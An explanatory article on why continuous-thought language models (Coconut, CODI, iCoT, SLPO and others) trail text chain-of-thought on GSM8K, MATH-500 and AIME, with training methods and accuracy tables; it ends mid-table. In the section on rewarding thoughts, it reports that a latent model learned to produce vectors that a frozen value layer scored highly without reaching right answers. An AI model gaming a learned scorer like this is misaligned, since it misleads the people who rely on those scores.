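# Why continuous-thought language models lag text chain-of-thought on mathematics benchmarks

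## What is a continuous thought, and how does a model use one to solve a math problem?

Continuous-thought language models work through the intermediate steps of a problem in vectors, which are long lists of numbers inside the network, instead of writing the steps out in words. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, December 2024) introduced the best-known design, Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought. The approach is attractive because writing is slow and a vector can hold more information than a word. On mathematics, though, most continuous-thought models have answered fewer problems correctly than the same networks do when they reason in writing.

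### Reasoning in text

A language model predicts text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a number or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, usually tens of thousands. The network computes only with numbers, so it uses a table to replace each incoming token with a vector, a list of numbers called the token's embedding. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model still common in this research, each embedding has 768 numbers.

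The embeddings pass through a stack of transformer layers, and in each layer every position draws on information from the positions before it. The top layer's output at each position is a vector called the hidden state. Hao and colleagues write the hidden state at position t as h_t, and the model's prediction of the next token as softmax(W h_t). W is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, so multiplying it by h_t gives every token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text, and runs again on the longer text.

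One run through the model's layers performs a fixed amount of computation, which may not be enough for a problem with several calculations that depend on one another. The usual remedy is text chain-of-thought (text CoT, which many papers call explicit CoT), in which the model writes its intermediate steps as ordinary tokens before it gives the answer. Each token adds another run through the layers, and each step can use the earlier results written in the text. Researchers compare text CoT with a no-CoT baseline, which is the same model trained to answer immediately. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters on grade-school word problems. The model solved 20.6% of the test problems when it wrote out solutions and 5.2% when it gave only the answer.

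### Feeding back the hidden state

In text CoT, the top-layer hidden state has one use, which is to choose a token. The next input is that token's embedding, and it is the same embedding whether the model was nearly certain of its choice or torn between two. A continuous thought is a hidden state that goes back into the model as its next input without first becoming a word. The two procedures differ in one line:

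- Text CoT: pick a token x from softmax(W h_t). The next input is its embedding, e(x).
- Coconut: the next input is h_t itself.

A hidden state can replace a word embedding as the model's input because the two have the same length. But a pretrained model has only received word embeddings, so it needs further training before it can use hidden states as input.

Coconut switches between two modes. A special marker after the question starts the latent mode, in which the model feeds its hidden states directly back in as input and predicts no words. Another marker ends this mode, and the model goes back to producing ordinary tokens. A researcher can still compute softmax(W h_t) for a continuous thought to see which words it is closest to, but this doesn't affect what the model does next.

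The number of thoughts a model gets before it must answer may be called its latent budget. Hao and colleagues tried both a small classifier to determine when to stop and a fixed number of thoughts for every problem. The two methods worked about equally well, so the researchers kept the fixed number, which was six for grade-school mathematics.

### One problem by both routes

An example from the Coconut paper concerns John, who has his grass cut back to 2 inches whenever it reaches 4. The grass grows half an inch a month and each cut costs $100. How much does he pay in a year? The solution has four steps:

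| Equation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 4-2=2 | inches of growth between cuts |
| 2/.5=4 | months between cuts |
| 12/4=3 | cuts in a year |
| 100*3=300 | dollars in a year |

The training data contain only the equations, not what they mean. A text-CoT model writes these equations one symbol at a time. At the end of the question, it converts its hidden state into a probability distribution over the vocabulary, picks "4", and takes the embedding of "4" as its next input. It then produces the minus sign, the "2", the equals sign and the result, "2", in the same way. That result is now a token that every later pass through the layers can look back at, and the model uses it immediately to write 2/.5=4. It continues this way through 100*3=300 and then states the answer, 300.

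A trained Coconut model starts from the same question, followed by the opening marker. The hidden state at that marker is the first continuous thought. The model takes it as the next input and runs it through its layers to produce the second thought. It repeats this until it has six thoughts, each computed with access to the question and all the earlier thoughts. The closing marker follows, and the model predicts a token from the hidden state there in the ordinary way. If the model answers correctly, that token is "300", and the model has produced it without first writing an equation or a "2", "4" or "3".

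The training schedule doesn't force each vector to represent a particular equation, although it does suggest a pairing in which thoughts one and two would be the subtraction, thoughts three and four the division by .5, and so on.

### How the curriculum removes the written steps

Nobody can write down the correct value of a continuous thought, so there is no target to train it on directly. Coconut gets round this with a curriculum, that is, training in stages that replace written steps with continuous thoughts a few at a time. For grade-school mathematics, Hao and colleagues put two thoughts in place of each step. On the grass problem the stages look like this:

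| Stage | Continuous thoughts | Text the model must still produce |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0 | 4-2=2, 2/.5=4, 12/4=3, 100*3=300, answer 300 |
| 1 | 2 | 2/.5=4, 12/4=3, 100*3=300, answer 300 |
| 2 | 4 | 12/4=3, 100*3=300, answer 300 |
| 3 | 6 | 100*3=300, answer 300 |
| Last | 6 | answer 300 |

The last stage deletes whatever text remains but, unlike the earlier stages, adds no thoughts. With the fourth equation gone, the model has to do the multiplication by 100 in the six thoughts it already has or in the run that produces the answer. This stage is meant to handle the minority of problems that take more than three steps. An eight-step problem loses five equations at once here and still gets only six thoughts.

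At every stage, the training loss covers only the remaining text. In stage 1, training therefore rewards the two thoughts only for making 2/.5=4 and everything after it easier to predict. They need not encode the equation they replaced, which Hao and colleagues consider an advantage because the model is free to find a better representation than the written one. Some later methods instead use step supervision, a loss that ties each latent position to the written step it stands for. Each continuous thought is a smooth function of what came before, so an error in the answer can flow back through all six thoughts and adjust the weights, whereas picking a discrete token would block that flow.

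Continuous thoughts make a model harder to train. A text-CoT model can learn from a whole written solution in one forward pass because every token is known beforehand. Continuous thoughts must be computed one after another, so training with six thoughts takes seven forward passes, which are hard to run in parallel. Training also became unstable when Hao and colleagues replaced each written step with three thoughts. The loss jumped sharply, especially at the switch to the last stage, and accuracy fell slightly.

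### Other ways to reason without writing

Continuous thoughts are one kind of latent reasoning, which means doing the intermediate work in vectors. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for continuous thoughts, in which the next input is g(h_t). Here h_t is the hidden state, and g either leaves it unchanged, as in Coconut, or is a function the model learns.

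*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses a small learned network for g and does not use the curriculum. A single model learns both to write out the steps, as a teacher, and to answer after six continuous thoughts, as a student. An extra loss pulls the student's hidden states at the token just before the answer towards the teacher's.

Soft tokens stay closer to words. In *Soft Thinking*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) let the model compute its usual probabilities for the next token, but then feed back the average of all the word embeddings, weighted by those probabilities, instead of a single word's embedding. This average always lies in the region that the word embeddings span. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) gives this as the reason models can process soft tokens without retraining. According to *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025), though, models rely mainly on the most probable word in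 the mixture.

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before making a prediction. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) classes this as a way of adding depth, because the model does more computation at each position without more parameters.

The simplest design is iCoT, introduced in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024). During training, it removes the written steps token by token from the front, without replacing them. The finished model goes straight from question to answer, like the no-CoT baseline, but it has learned from the steps. Coconut's curriculum is adapted from iCoT's.

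### Why anyone wants this

The practical reason for using continuous thoughts is speed, since a model generates tokens in sequence and a long chain of reasoning takes longer. On grade-school problems, Hao and colleagues counted an average of 25.0 generated tokens for text CoT and 8.2 for Coconut, including its six continuous thoughts. The time per problem fell from 0.26 seconds to 0.09, compared with 0.03 for the no-CoT baseline. Shen and colleagues found that CODI was about 2.7 times as fast as text CoT when the written chains were bare equations, and 5.9 times as fast when they were full sentences. Text CoT can also get some of that second speedup by keeping only the equations, which shortens the average chain in their training data from 49.0 tokens to 20.3.

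The other reason is that a hidden state has room for more information than a token. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a token carries about 15 bits, enough to pick one entry from a vocabulary of about 33,000, while a hidden state of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 40,960 bits, roughly 2,700 times as much. The larger figure measures storage, so it is an upper limit, and a trained model may fill only part of that space with useful information or be able to use only part of it later.

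Hao and colleagues tested continuous thoughts on a logic puzzle that requires finding a path through a network of statements. They found that a continuous thought could represent several possible next steps at once, while a written chain has to commit to one. But Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in a control model trained on the same curriculum with no hidden states fed back, so the pattern can't be attributed to continuous thoughts.

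### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 human-written grade-school word problems. Cobbe and colleagues designed it so that a bright middle-school student could solve every problem in two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. The test set has 1,319 problems. In the original solutions, each calculation also appears as a bare equation between double angle brackets, which let a calculator fill in the result. Research on latent reasoning adopted these equations as its standard format for written steps.

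GSM8K has only about 7,500 training problems. In preliminary experiments for *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, an early attempt to move reasoning out of the text, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) found that their method needed many more. They had GPT-4 generate 400,000 new problems in the same format, cleaned the result, and called it GSM8K-Aug. Coconut and CODI train on a version with 385,620 problems. A typical solution in full sentences has 59 tokens by Deng and colleagues' count, and the equation-only chains average about 20.

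The MATH dataset contains 12,500 problems from American high-school mathematics contests, in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, 2021). One sample problem is to count the different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from a red one, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones (the answer is 7). University students were given an hour to solve 20 of the problems. A student who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medalist of the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. MATH-500 is a representative subset of 500 problems, according to *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026). *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) reports 7.7 steps per GPT-4 solution in a sample of 150 MATH test problems, where a step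 can be a whole line of algebra or argument.

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a three-hour, 15-question contest for students who did well in an earlier round. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Hendrycks and colleagues rate its problems at their highest difficulty level. According to *Thinking Machines* (2025), the AIME 2024 benchmark combines that year's two exams into 30 problems, so each problem is worth more than three percentage points.

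Solution lengths are easiest to compare when one model has solved all the sets. Zhang and colleagues report them for QwQ-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters that reasons at length in text:

| Benchmark | Test problems | Average tokens per correct solution, QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1,556 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 4,156 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 12,080 |

On GSM8K, QwQ-32B writes about 75 times as many tokens as the bare equations would take, so the ratio between benchmarks matters more than the totals. Its AIME solutions are nearly eight times as long as its GSM8K ones, even with failed attempts left out. Shen and colleagues got CODI to replace about three tokens of equations, or about eight tokens of prose, with each latent position. At those rates, an AIME solution of 12,080 tokens would take roughly 1,500 to 3,900 positions, all computed in sequence, compared with the six that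 Coconut and CODI use.

Raw accuracy is a poor way to compare methods across these benchmarks, because the base models differ so much in strength. A better measure is the recovered share, the part of the benefit of written reasoning that a latent method keeps:

recovered share = (latent accuracy − no-CoT accuracy) / (text-CoT accuracy − no-CoT accuracy)

Suppose a model solves 20% of the problems when it answers immediately, 60% with text CoT and 50% with continuous thoughts. Text CoT adds 40 percentage points and continuous thoughts add 30, so the recovered share is 30/40, or 75%. The share would be 0% if continuous thoughts were no more accurate than answering immediately, and 100% if they were as accurate as text CoT.

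## How far do continuous thoughts trail text on grade-school math?

The first measurement of the gap comes from the Coconut paper. Hao and colleagues trained copies of GPT-2 on GSM8K-Aug, each to reason in a different way, and tested them on GSM8K. They took the iCoT score from the paper that introduced iCoT and measured the rest themselves.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens generated | Seconds per problem |
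|---|---|---|---|
| Text CoT | 42.9% | 25.0 | 0.26 |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 8.2 | 0.09 |
| iCoT | 30.0% | 2.2 | not reported |
| No-CoT baseline | 16.5% | 2.2 | 0.03 |

Text CoT beat Coconut by 8.8 percentage points, or about 116 problems. Hao and colleagues report a margin of 1.5 points on Coconut's score and 0.2 on the text score, so chance variation in training is unlikely to explain the difference.

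### What share of the benefit survives

Coconut's recovered share follows from the scores in the table:

- Gain from text CoT: 42.9 − 16.5 = 26.4 points
- Gain from Coconut: 34.1 − 16.5 = 17.6 points
- Recovered share: 17.6 / 26.4 = 67%

Coconut kept about two thirds of the benefit of written steps and generated about a third as many tokens. Some papers instead divide the latent accuracy by the text accuracy, which would give Coconut 79%. This ratio overstates the benefit kept, since even the no-CoT baseline would get 38%.

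The recovered share also has a weakness because it depends on two baselines, and different laboratories get different baselines from the same GPT-2. Shen and colleagues measured 44.1% for text CoT and 19.1% for no-CoT, which makes Coconut's 34.1% a recovered share of 60%. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, list a later Coconut result of 36.6%, with ten thoughts instead of six, beside baselines of 42.7% and 19.1%, which makes the recovered share 74%. Two thirds is a reasonable middle estimate, but a difference of a few points between two methods from different papers means little.

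### iCoT, which has no thoughts at all

iCoT is a demanding rival for Coconut because it takes no longer to run than the no-CoT baseline and still solves nearly twice as many problems. Its recovered share is 51% against the baselines in the Coconut paper and 61% against its own, which were 41% for text and 13% for no-CoT. Coconut's lead over it is therefore fairly small, and how small depends on whose baselines one uses.

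Deng and colleagues also trained iCoT on larger models, with very uneven results:

| Model | Text CoT | iCoT | No-CoT | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 41% | 30% | 13% | 61% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 44% | 35% | 17% | 67% |
| Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters) | 74% | 31% | 28% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 51% | 38% | 43% |

Microsoft's Phi-3 lost nearly all the benefit of written reasoning. Shen and colleagues got an even worse result when they trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with iCoT. It scored 19.0%, well below the 30.9% of a model trained to answer immediately.

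Deng and colleagues used the same method to teach GPT-2 Small to multiply two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy and no written steps, where a text chain takes about 246 tokens. Ordinary training without steps gave only 29% accuracy on four-digit numbers. A network this small can thus learn to do a long calculation without writing it down, at least when every problem follows the same procedure. Word problems are less regular, because the model has to work out from the story which calculations to do and in what order.

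### A logic test where Coconut came out ahead

The ranking reverses on ProsQA, a path-finding logic puzzle that Hao and colleagues designed. Each question lists statements such as "Every shumpus is a rempus" and then asks, for example, whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. Coconut got 97.0% right with an average of 14.2 tokens, compared with 77.5% and 49.4 tokens for text CoT. The text model often followed a wrong path to the wrong concept or generated a statement that wasn't in the question.

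This is a real advantage over text, but continuous thoughts may not be the source of it, since iCoT scored 98.2% without them. Text CoT scored only 0.8 points above the no-CoT baseline of 76.7% here, so the recovered share of that gain, about 2,500%, is meaningless.

The shortest path in a ProsQA problem averages 3.8 steps, and GSM8K problems take two to eight, so the two tests don't obviously differ in the length of reasoning they require. But each step in ProsQA selects a statement that is already in the question, while a step in GSM8K produces a new number, which has to be exactly right for the next step to work.

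### Equations in place of sentences

Most of these models learned from bare equations. This format might handicap the text model by taking away the language it learned in pretraining.

The earliest comparison did treat the two sides differently. In 2023, Deng and colleagues trained their text-CoT model on full sentences, but used only the equations for the model that taught their latent one. Later papers usually give both sides the equations. Shen and colleagues trained on each format in turn, and the text models did better with equations:

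| Model | Text CoT, equations | Text CoT, sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44.1% | 34.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.6% | 54.1% |

Shen and colleagues' explanation is that the extra words add noise and make the solutions harder to imitate. The effect may shrink in larger models. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, Fan and colleagues got 71.5% using equations and 68.4% using sentences. The sentences also nearly tripled the text model's reasoning time, from 339 to 964 milliseconds per problem. Among models fine-tuned on this data, text CoT is therefore most accurate and fastest with equations.

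Latent methods differ in how much they depend on reasoning chains written as equations. On Llama-3.2-1B, CODI, which uses one model as both teacher and student, recovered 80% of the gain from text chain-of-thought with equations and 81% with sentences. On GPT-2, iCoT's accuracy fell from 30.1% with equations to 3.2% with sentences, far below the no-CoT baseline. Shen and colleagues attribute the drop to the longer chains, which make a curriculum harder to learn. Coconut uses a similar curriculum and might have the same problem, but they couldn't test it because its code was not public at the time.

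### Is the text baseline as strong as it could be?

A second worry is that fine-tuning may weaken the text baseline, which is usually a pretrained model fine-tuned on the short equations. If the model could already reason better by writing longer explanations, fine-tuning may have replaced that method with a worse one.

Meta, which makes the Llama models, publishes GSM8K scores for the versions it has trained to follow instructions. Its model card, in the copy hosted by NVIDIA, gives results for text CoT with eight examples in the prompt. Fan and colleagues started from the same two models:

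| Model | Meta's score | After fine-tuning on equations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 44.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 77.7% | 71.5% |

Fine-tuning raised the 1B model's score by 14 points and lowered the 3B model's by about 6. This is probably because the 1B model was weak at these problems and had much to learn from 385,000 solutions, while the 3B model could already solve most of them and lost some of its own method. Meta used its own evaluation software, so part of either change may come from differences in prompting and scoring.

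At 3 billion parameters, the size of the gap depends on the baseline. LOTUS, the looped model of Fan and colleagues, scores 70.0%, which is 1.5 points below the fine-tuned baseline and 7.7 below Meta's figure. The fine-tuned baseline shares LOTUS's starting model and training data, so the smaller gap isolates the effect of reasoning in vectors. The larger gap is closer to the accuracy a user would lose by switching to LOTUS.

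This does little to weaken the original GPT-2 result. GPT-2 had no instruction training, so the equations could not displace a well-developed tendency to solve problems in writing.

### Less accurate, or less accurate for the same computation?

Text CoT also used about three times as many sequential steps per problem as Coconut, so the 8.8-point gap is not a comparison at equal computation.

Hao and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by shortening the text chains. They trained models to skip the first one, two, three or all of the written steps, as iCoT does, and plotted accuracy against the number of tokens generated. Accuracy fell quickly as the chains got shorter, and Coconut did better than text models that generated a similar number of tokens.

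That is a harsh way to shorten a chain, however, because the model has to do the first calculations without writing anything down. Shen and colleagues, for a different purpose, used a gentler method. They trained GPT-2 to write only the intermediate results, as in "20, 7, 27", and then the answer. It scored 34.0%, almost the same as Coconut. Three numbers and their punctuation take about six tokens, and Coconut uses six thoughts. The two scores come from different laboratories, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that a continuous thought in Coconut helped about as much as a well-chosen written token.

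Coconut uses fewer reasoning steps than text, but giving it more has not helped so far. Shen and colleagues varied the number of thoughts for both Coconut and CODI, and accuracy peaked at six for each. They suggest that most of these problems don't need more, and that longer sequences of thoughts are harder to train. Yet the text models benefit from about 20 tokens of reasoning on the same problems.

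The time saved is also hard to turn into accuracy. In the 0.26 seconds that text CoT takes, Coconut could answer nearly three times, but it would give the same answer each time because nothing in the process is random. Shen and colleagues list this lack of randomness as a limitation of CODI. A text model, by contrast, can write several different solutions to a problem and choose the most common answer.

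The GPT-2 results support the claim that Coconut is less accurate than text CoT when each method runs at its best setting, but not that it is less accurate for the same computation. At around eight tokens, Coconut is more accurate than one kind of shortened text CoT and about as accurate as another. Text CoT reaches higher accuracy because it can make use of more tokens.

For newer methods, it also matters what one means by computation. Coconut produces its thoughts one at a time, so fewer steps mean both less waiting and less arithmetic. Other designs work on many latent positions in parallel. One of them, PCCoT, refines 24 positions together over three passes. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) compares several methods on one GPU, with one question at a time:

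| Method | Accuracy as a share of text CoT's | Speed relative to text CoT |
|---|---|---|
| CODI | 94% | 2.0 times |
| PCCoT | 91% | 3.9 times |
| The paper's own model, FLaRe | 97% | 3.9 times |

These percentages use the more favorable scale, which does not subtract what the model can do without reasoning. The speeds measure waiting time, so a parallel method can be faster than text while doing more arithmetic. LOTUS, for instance, runs 150 positions through the network six times, for a total of 900 token-sized computations, while a chain of equations needs about 25. It still finishes its reasoning in 133 milliseconds, compared with 339 for text.

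The sequential methods are slower to train than text chain-of-thought, so their savings come only when the finished model is in use. According to *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), training with Coconut's kind of recurrence takes about ten times as long with ten latent steps.

### Why researchers still test on GSM8K

Leading text models have nearly solved GSM8K. A score of 90% ranks only about 15th in LLM Reference's list of published scores, whose entries were checked in November 2026. In a 2024 comparison by Deng and colleagues, GPT-4 had already reached 91% with text CoT, but only 44% when it had to answer without it.

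The benchmark is still hard for the models in this research, which leaves plenty of room for methods to differ in score. GPT-2 fails more than half the problems even with text CoT, and the fine-tuned 3B Llama model fails more than a quarter. Researchers also want scores they can compare with earlier ones. Fan and colleagues say they test on mathematics because previous work on latent reasoning did.

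Grade-school math also has suitable training data. Most latent methods need worked solutions to learn from, and GSM8K-Aug supplies hundreds of thousands, already divided into steps. *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (November 2026), which mixes written tokens with latent ones, still uses it for training and as its main test. The solutions are also conveniently short. Fan and colleagues found that 99% of them have at most six steps, which is why LOTUS has six blocks of latent positions, one for each step.

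## How far do they trail on competition mathematics?

Researchers have tested only a few continuous-thought models on competition problems, and most of those scored far below models that reason in text. Özeren and Assenmacher (2025) made the most direct comparison in *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs*. They trained one version of a model to reason in text and another to reason in continuous thoughts, then applied the same kind of reinforcement learning to both.

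### One model trained both ways

Özeren and Assenmacher fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on 300,000 GSM8K-Aug solutions written in full sentences to produce the text model. They then trained that model with Coconut's curriculum on the same solutions, ending with six continuous thoughts, to produce the continuous-thought model. Finally, they trained both models with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, on 10,000 problems from a different mathematics collection.

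| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Tokens per MATH-500 answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text CoT, fine-tuned | 62.6% | 22.0% | 290 |
| Text CoT, then GRPO | 72.6% | 38.7% | 366 |
| Coconut-style, fine-tuned | 22.6% | 8.5% | 19 |
| Coconut-style, then GRPO | 21.8% | 9.2% | 18 |

Before reinforcement learning, the text model solved about 110 of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500, and the latent model solved about 43. The gap was 13.5 percentage points, compared with 40.0 on GSM8K, but the text model's lower score on MATH-500 left less room for a gap. As a proportion of the text model's score, the latent model kept 36% on GSM8K and 39% on MATH-500, so harder problems alone didn't widen the relative gap. Reinforcement learning widened it by adding 16.7 points to the text model's MATH-500 score and only 0.7 to the latent model's, which left the latent model with 24% of the text model's score. The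 study has no baseline without chain-of-thought, so the recovered share can't be calculated.

This latent model was weak even for Coconut, since Hao and colleagues got 34.1% on GSM8K from a GPT-2 about a twelfth its size. Training on full sentences is probably part of the reason, since iCoT also did badly with them. It can't be the whole reason, because Jung (2026), in *Dropout-GRPO*, trained Coconut from the same Qwen model on GSM8K-Aug's short steps and still reached only 27.3%.

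The fine-tuning data contained only grade-school problems, so the MATH-500 scores also measure how well the models transfer to harder ones. Training on that data did little for competition mathematics, even when the model reasoned in text. The fine-tuned text model scored slightly lower on MATH-500 than the original Qwen model, which scored 25.4% with one worked example in its prompt. Extra training in the last stage of the curriculum raised the latent model's GSM8K score but lowered its MATH-500 score.

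### Why reinforcement learning helped only the text model

GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, rewards a model for correct final answers without showing it how to reach them. One update has four steps:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, drawing each token at random from its predicted probabilities.
2. A program checks the final answers and gives each solution a reward, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. (Özeren and Assenmacher added a reward for following the required format.)
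3. Each solution gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward. If one solution in four is right, its advantage is 0.75 and each of the others has −0.25.
4. The update makes the tokens of solutions with a positive advantage more probable, and the tokens of the rest less probable.

The last step needs a probability for each solution. For text this is easy to compute, because the model gives a probability for every token y_t it picks, given the question x and the tokens before it:

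log p(solution) = Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_t−1)

When a 290-token solution is correct, the update reinforces all 290 choices, including the choice of method and each intermediate calculation.

The network computes each continuous thought as a single vector rather than choosing it from alternatives, so the thought has no probability to include in the sum for the GRPO loss. Özeren and Assenmacher therefore had to leave the six thoughts out of the loss and apply it only to the tokens that follow them. The reward still changed the thoughts during training, but only indirectly, through their effect on the probability of the answer.

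The latent steps also limit what the model can try. Nothing in them is random, so the model's samples differ only in the answer it reads off them. After GRPO, its samples on GSM8K became less varied: the share of problems with at least one correct answer in four tries fell from 29.9% to 24.1%.

The other difference is that the text model's solutions got longer during GRPO training, as usually happens with text models. Its average GSM8K solution grew from 105 tokens to 216, while the latent model used six thoughts both before and after training.

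### Rewarding the thoughts themselves

Özeren and Assenmacher then tried to give the thoughts a training signal of their own. They added a value model, a single linear layer that estimates from each continuous thought the chance that the final answer will be right. They trained this layer on the latent model's answers to 20,000 problems. Next they adjusted the latent model to produce thoughts with higher estimates.

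Training became unstable because the layer had to keep learning as the thoughts changed, and the losses of both parts fluctuated. Freezing the layer made training smooth, and its estimates rose steadily, but accuracy did not. The frozen layer was scoring thoughts unlike those it had been trained on, and the latent model learned to produce vectors that scored well without leading to right answers. The final scores were 22.7% on GSM8K and 8.4% on MATH-500, almost the same as at the start.

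Letting the model think for longer didn't help much either:

| Continuous thoughts at test time | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.2% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 8.5% |
| 6 (as in training) | 22.6% | 8.5% |
| 16 | 22.3% | 10.0% |
| 64 | 2.7% | 0.8% |

Cutting this model from six thoughts to two barely lowered its scores, so it was hardly using the other four. The small rise on MATH-500 at 16 thoughts amounts to seven or eight problems. At 64 thoughts the model broke down, probably because it had never processed such long sequences of its own vectors. Training with more thoughts from the start might still improve the scores.

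### Making the thoughts random

Several later methods try to add what GRPO lacked here, starting with randomness. They usually get it from dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units. Each selection produces slightly different thoughts, so the model can attempt a problem in several ways.

You, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models*, used dropout to sample many latent chains from already trained models. This can help a good deal on grade-school problems. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained with Latent-SFT solved 44.5% of GSM8K with dropout off, and solved 64.9% at least once in 16 random tries. The effect on MATH-500 was small. With 16 tries, a 4-billion-parameter latent-reasoning model went from 20.3% to 22.0%, and a 2-billion version from 11.5% to 13.0%. The paper reports no text model alongside those results,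 but Özeren and Assenmacher's fine-tuned text model started from a similar 22.0% and reached 32.0% in only four tries. The latent samples were apparently too alike, or too far from a solution, for more tries to help much.

These figures also assume that someone can recognize the right answer among the samples. A majority vote is one practical way to choose. With eight samples, it chose correctly for 33.6% of GSM8K problems, while a scorer that You, Li and colleagues trained to read the latent vectors did so for 35.4%.

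Jung used the same kind of randomness for training. In a test without it, every attempt at a problem gave the same answer and earned the same reward, so all the advantages were zero and GSM8K accuracy stayed at 27.29%. Jung's method draws one dropout pattern for each attempt and keeps it fixed through all six thoughts. The training program stores the pattern and reuses it for the update, so it adjusts the same chain it graded. With 32 attempts per problem, GRPO had differences in reward to learn from, and accuracy rose to 29.01%.

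The gain is small, and some of it may have come from the GRPO training set, which included the 1,319 problems of GSM-Hard. These are the GSM8K test problems with larger numbers. Jung did not train a text model for comparison, but the original Qwen model scored 62.47% when it reasoned in text with no examples, more than twice the score of the best latent version.

Jung didn't test on MATH or AIME because suitable training data wasn't available. Coconut's curriculum needs short steps like those in GSM8K-Aug, but the available solutions to competition problems are derivations that run to several paragraphs. An experiment by Özeren and Assenmacher supports this explanation. For each new thought, they removed a fixed 12 tokens instead of a whole step, a change that would let the curriculum run on any text. In a comparison that used a shorter version of the training, this change lowered MATH-500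 accuracy from 11.3% to 3.4%.

### Giving the thoughts a probability

Randomness makes the attempts differ, but the reward still acts only through the answer tokens. SLPO, which You, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy*, introduced, adds an artificial probability for each thought. At every step it runs the network four times with different dropout patterns and takes the mean μ and variance σ² of the resulting vectors. It then treats the thought h that the model actually used as a random draw from a bell-shaped distribution around μ:

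log p(h) = −‖h − μ‖² / (2σ²) − (d/2) log(2πσ²)

Here d is the number of entries in the vector. The closer h is to the mean μ, the higher its probability. Training moves μ towards the thoughts in attempts that earn above-average rewards and away from the thoughts in attempts that earn below-average ones. SLPO also uses the rewards to train a small classifier that decides after each thought whether to stop, with a limit of 12 thoughts. It therefore deals with both obstacles that Özeren and Assenmacher named, the missing probabilities and the fixed length.

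You, Liu and colleagues applied SLPO to Coconut and CODI models built on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, and tested them on three grade-school benchmarks. These are the results for Llama-3.2-1B:

| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text CoT, fine-tuned | 54.1% | 15.7% | 99.3% |
| CODI | 55.2% | 12.8% | 95.5% |
| CODI with SLPO | 55.3% | 13.2% | 96.4% |
| Coconut | 21.2% | 4.6% | 41.1% |
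| Coconut with SLPO | 22.4% | 5.8% | 46.9% |

CODI with SLPO beats the text model on GSM8K by 1.2 points, but CODI was already ahead before the reinforcement learning, which added at most one correct answer. The text model is ahead on the other two benchmarks. Its GSM8K score is also a low baseline, since Fan and colleagues got 58.4% from the same Llama model with text, and Shen and colleagues got 61.6%. The text model had no reinforcement learning in this comparison. A text model trained with GRPO appears only in a separate experiment with soft tokens.

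SLPO helped more when the model had several attempts at a problem. With eight samples per problem, the Coconut model got at least one right answer on 57.1% of MultiArith problems, up from 45.0%. The learned stopping rule had a modest effect. Harder problems tended to get more thoughts, but the correlation was weak (0.26 on the test problems). The Llama version of CODI averaged 6.3 thoughts on GSM8K, out of a maximum of 12.

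Two related methods from 2026 add little to the comparison with text on competition problems. *Beyond Imitation* introduces ATP-Latent, which trains Llama-3.2-1B first on worked solutions and then with reinforcement learning. Its tests also use grade-school problems, and its text baseline received only fine-tuning. Latent-GRPO uses mixtures of word embeddings, so it is closer to soft tokens than to Coconut.

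### A claim to beat text

Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Latent Thought Flow* that their latent method is more accurate than text CoT on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The method draws each thought from a learned bell-shaped distribution, so every chain has a probability. Training aims to make the model produce each chain with a frequency proportional to its reward, V × exp(−λT), where V measures the quality of the answer, T is the number of thoughts and λ sets the penalty for length. The model can therefore produce a variety of good chains instead of converging on a single best one. On Llama-3.2-1B, the method scored 37.1% on grade-school problems, against 25.9% for GRPO applied to latent thoughts.

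The comparison with text doesn't hold up, because the text baseline is far too weak. It had no reinforcement learning, but that is the smaller problem. One of the four models is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small Qwen model that learned from the long written solutions of DeepSeek-R1. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2026), in *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts*, tested the same model in text without any further training:

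| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Grade-school problems | Tokens or thoughts used |
|---|---|---|
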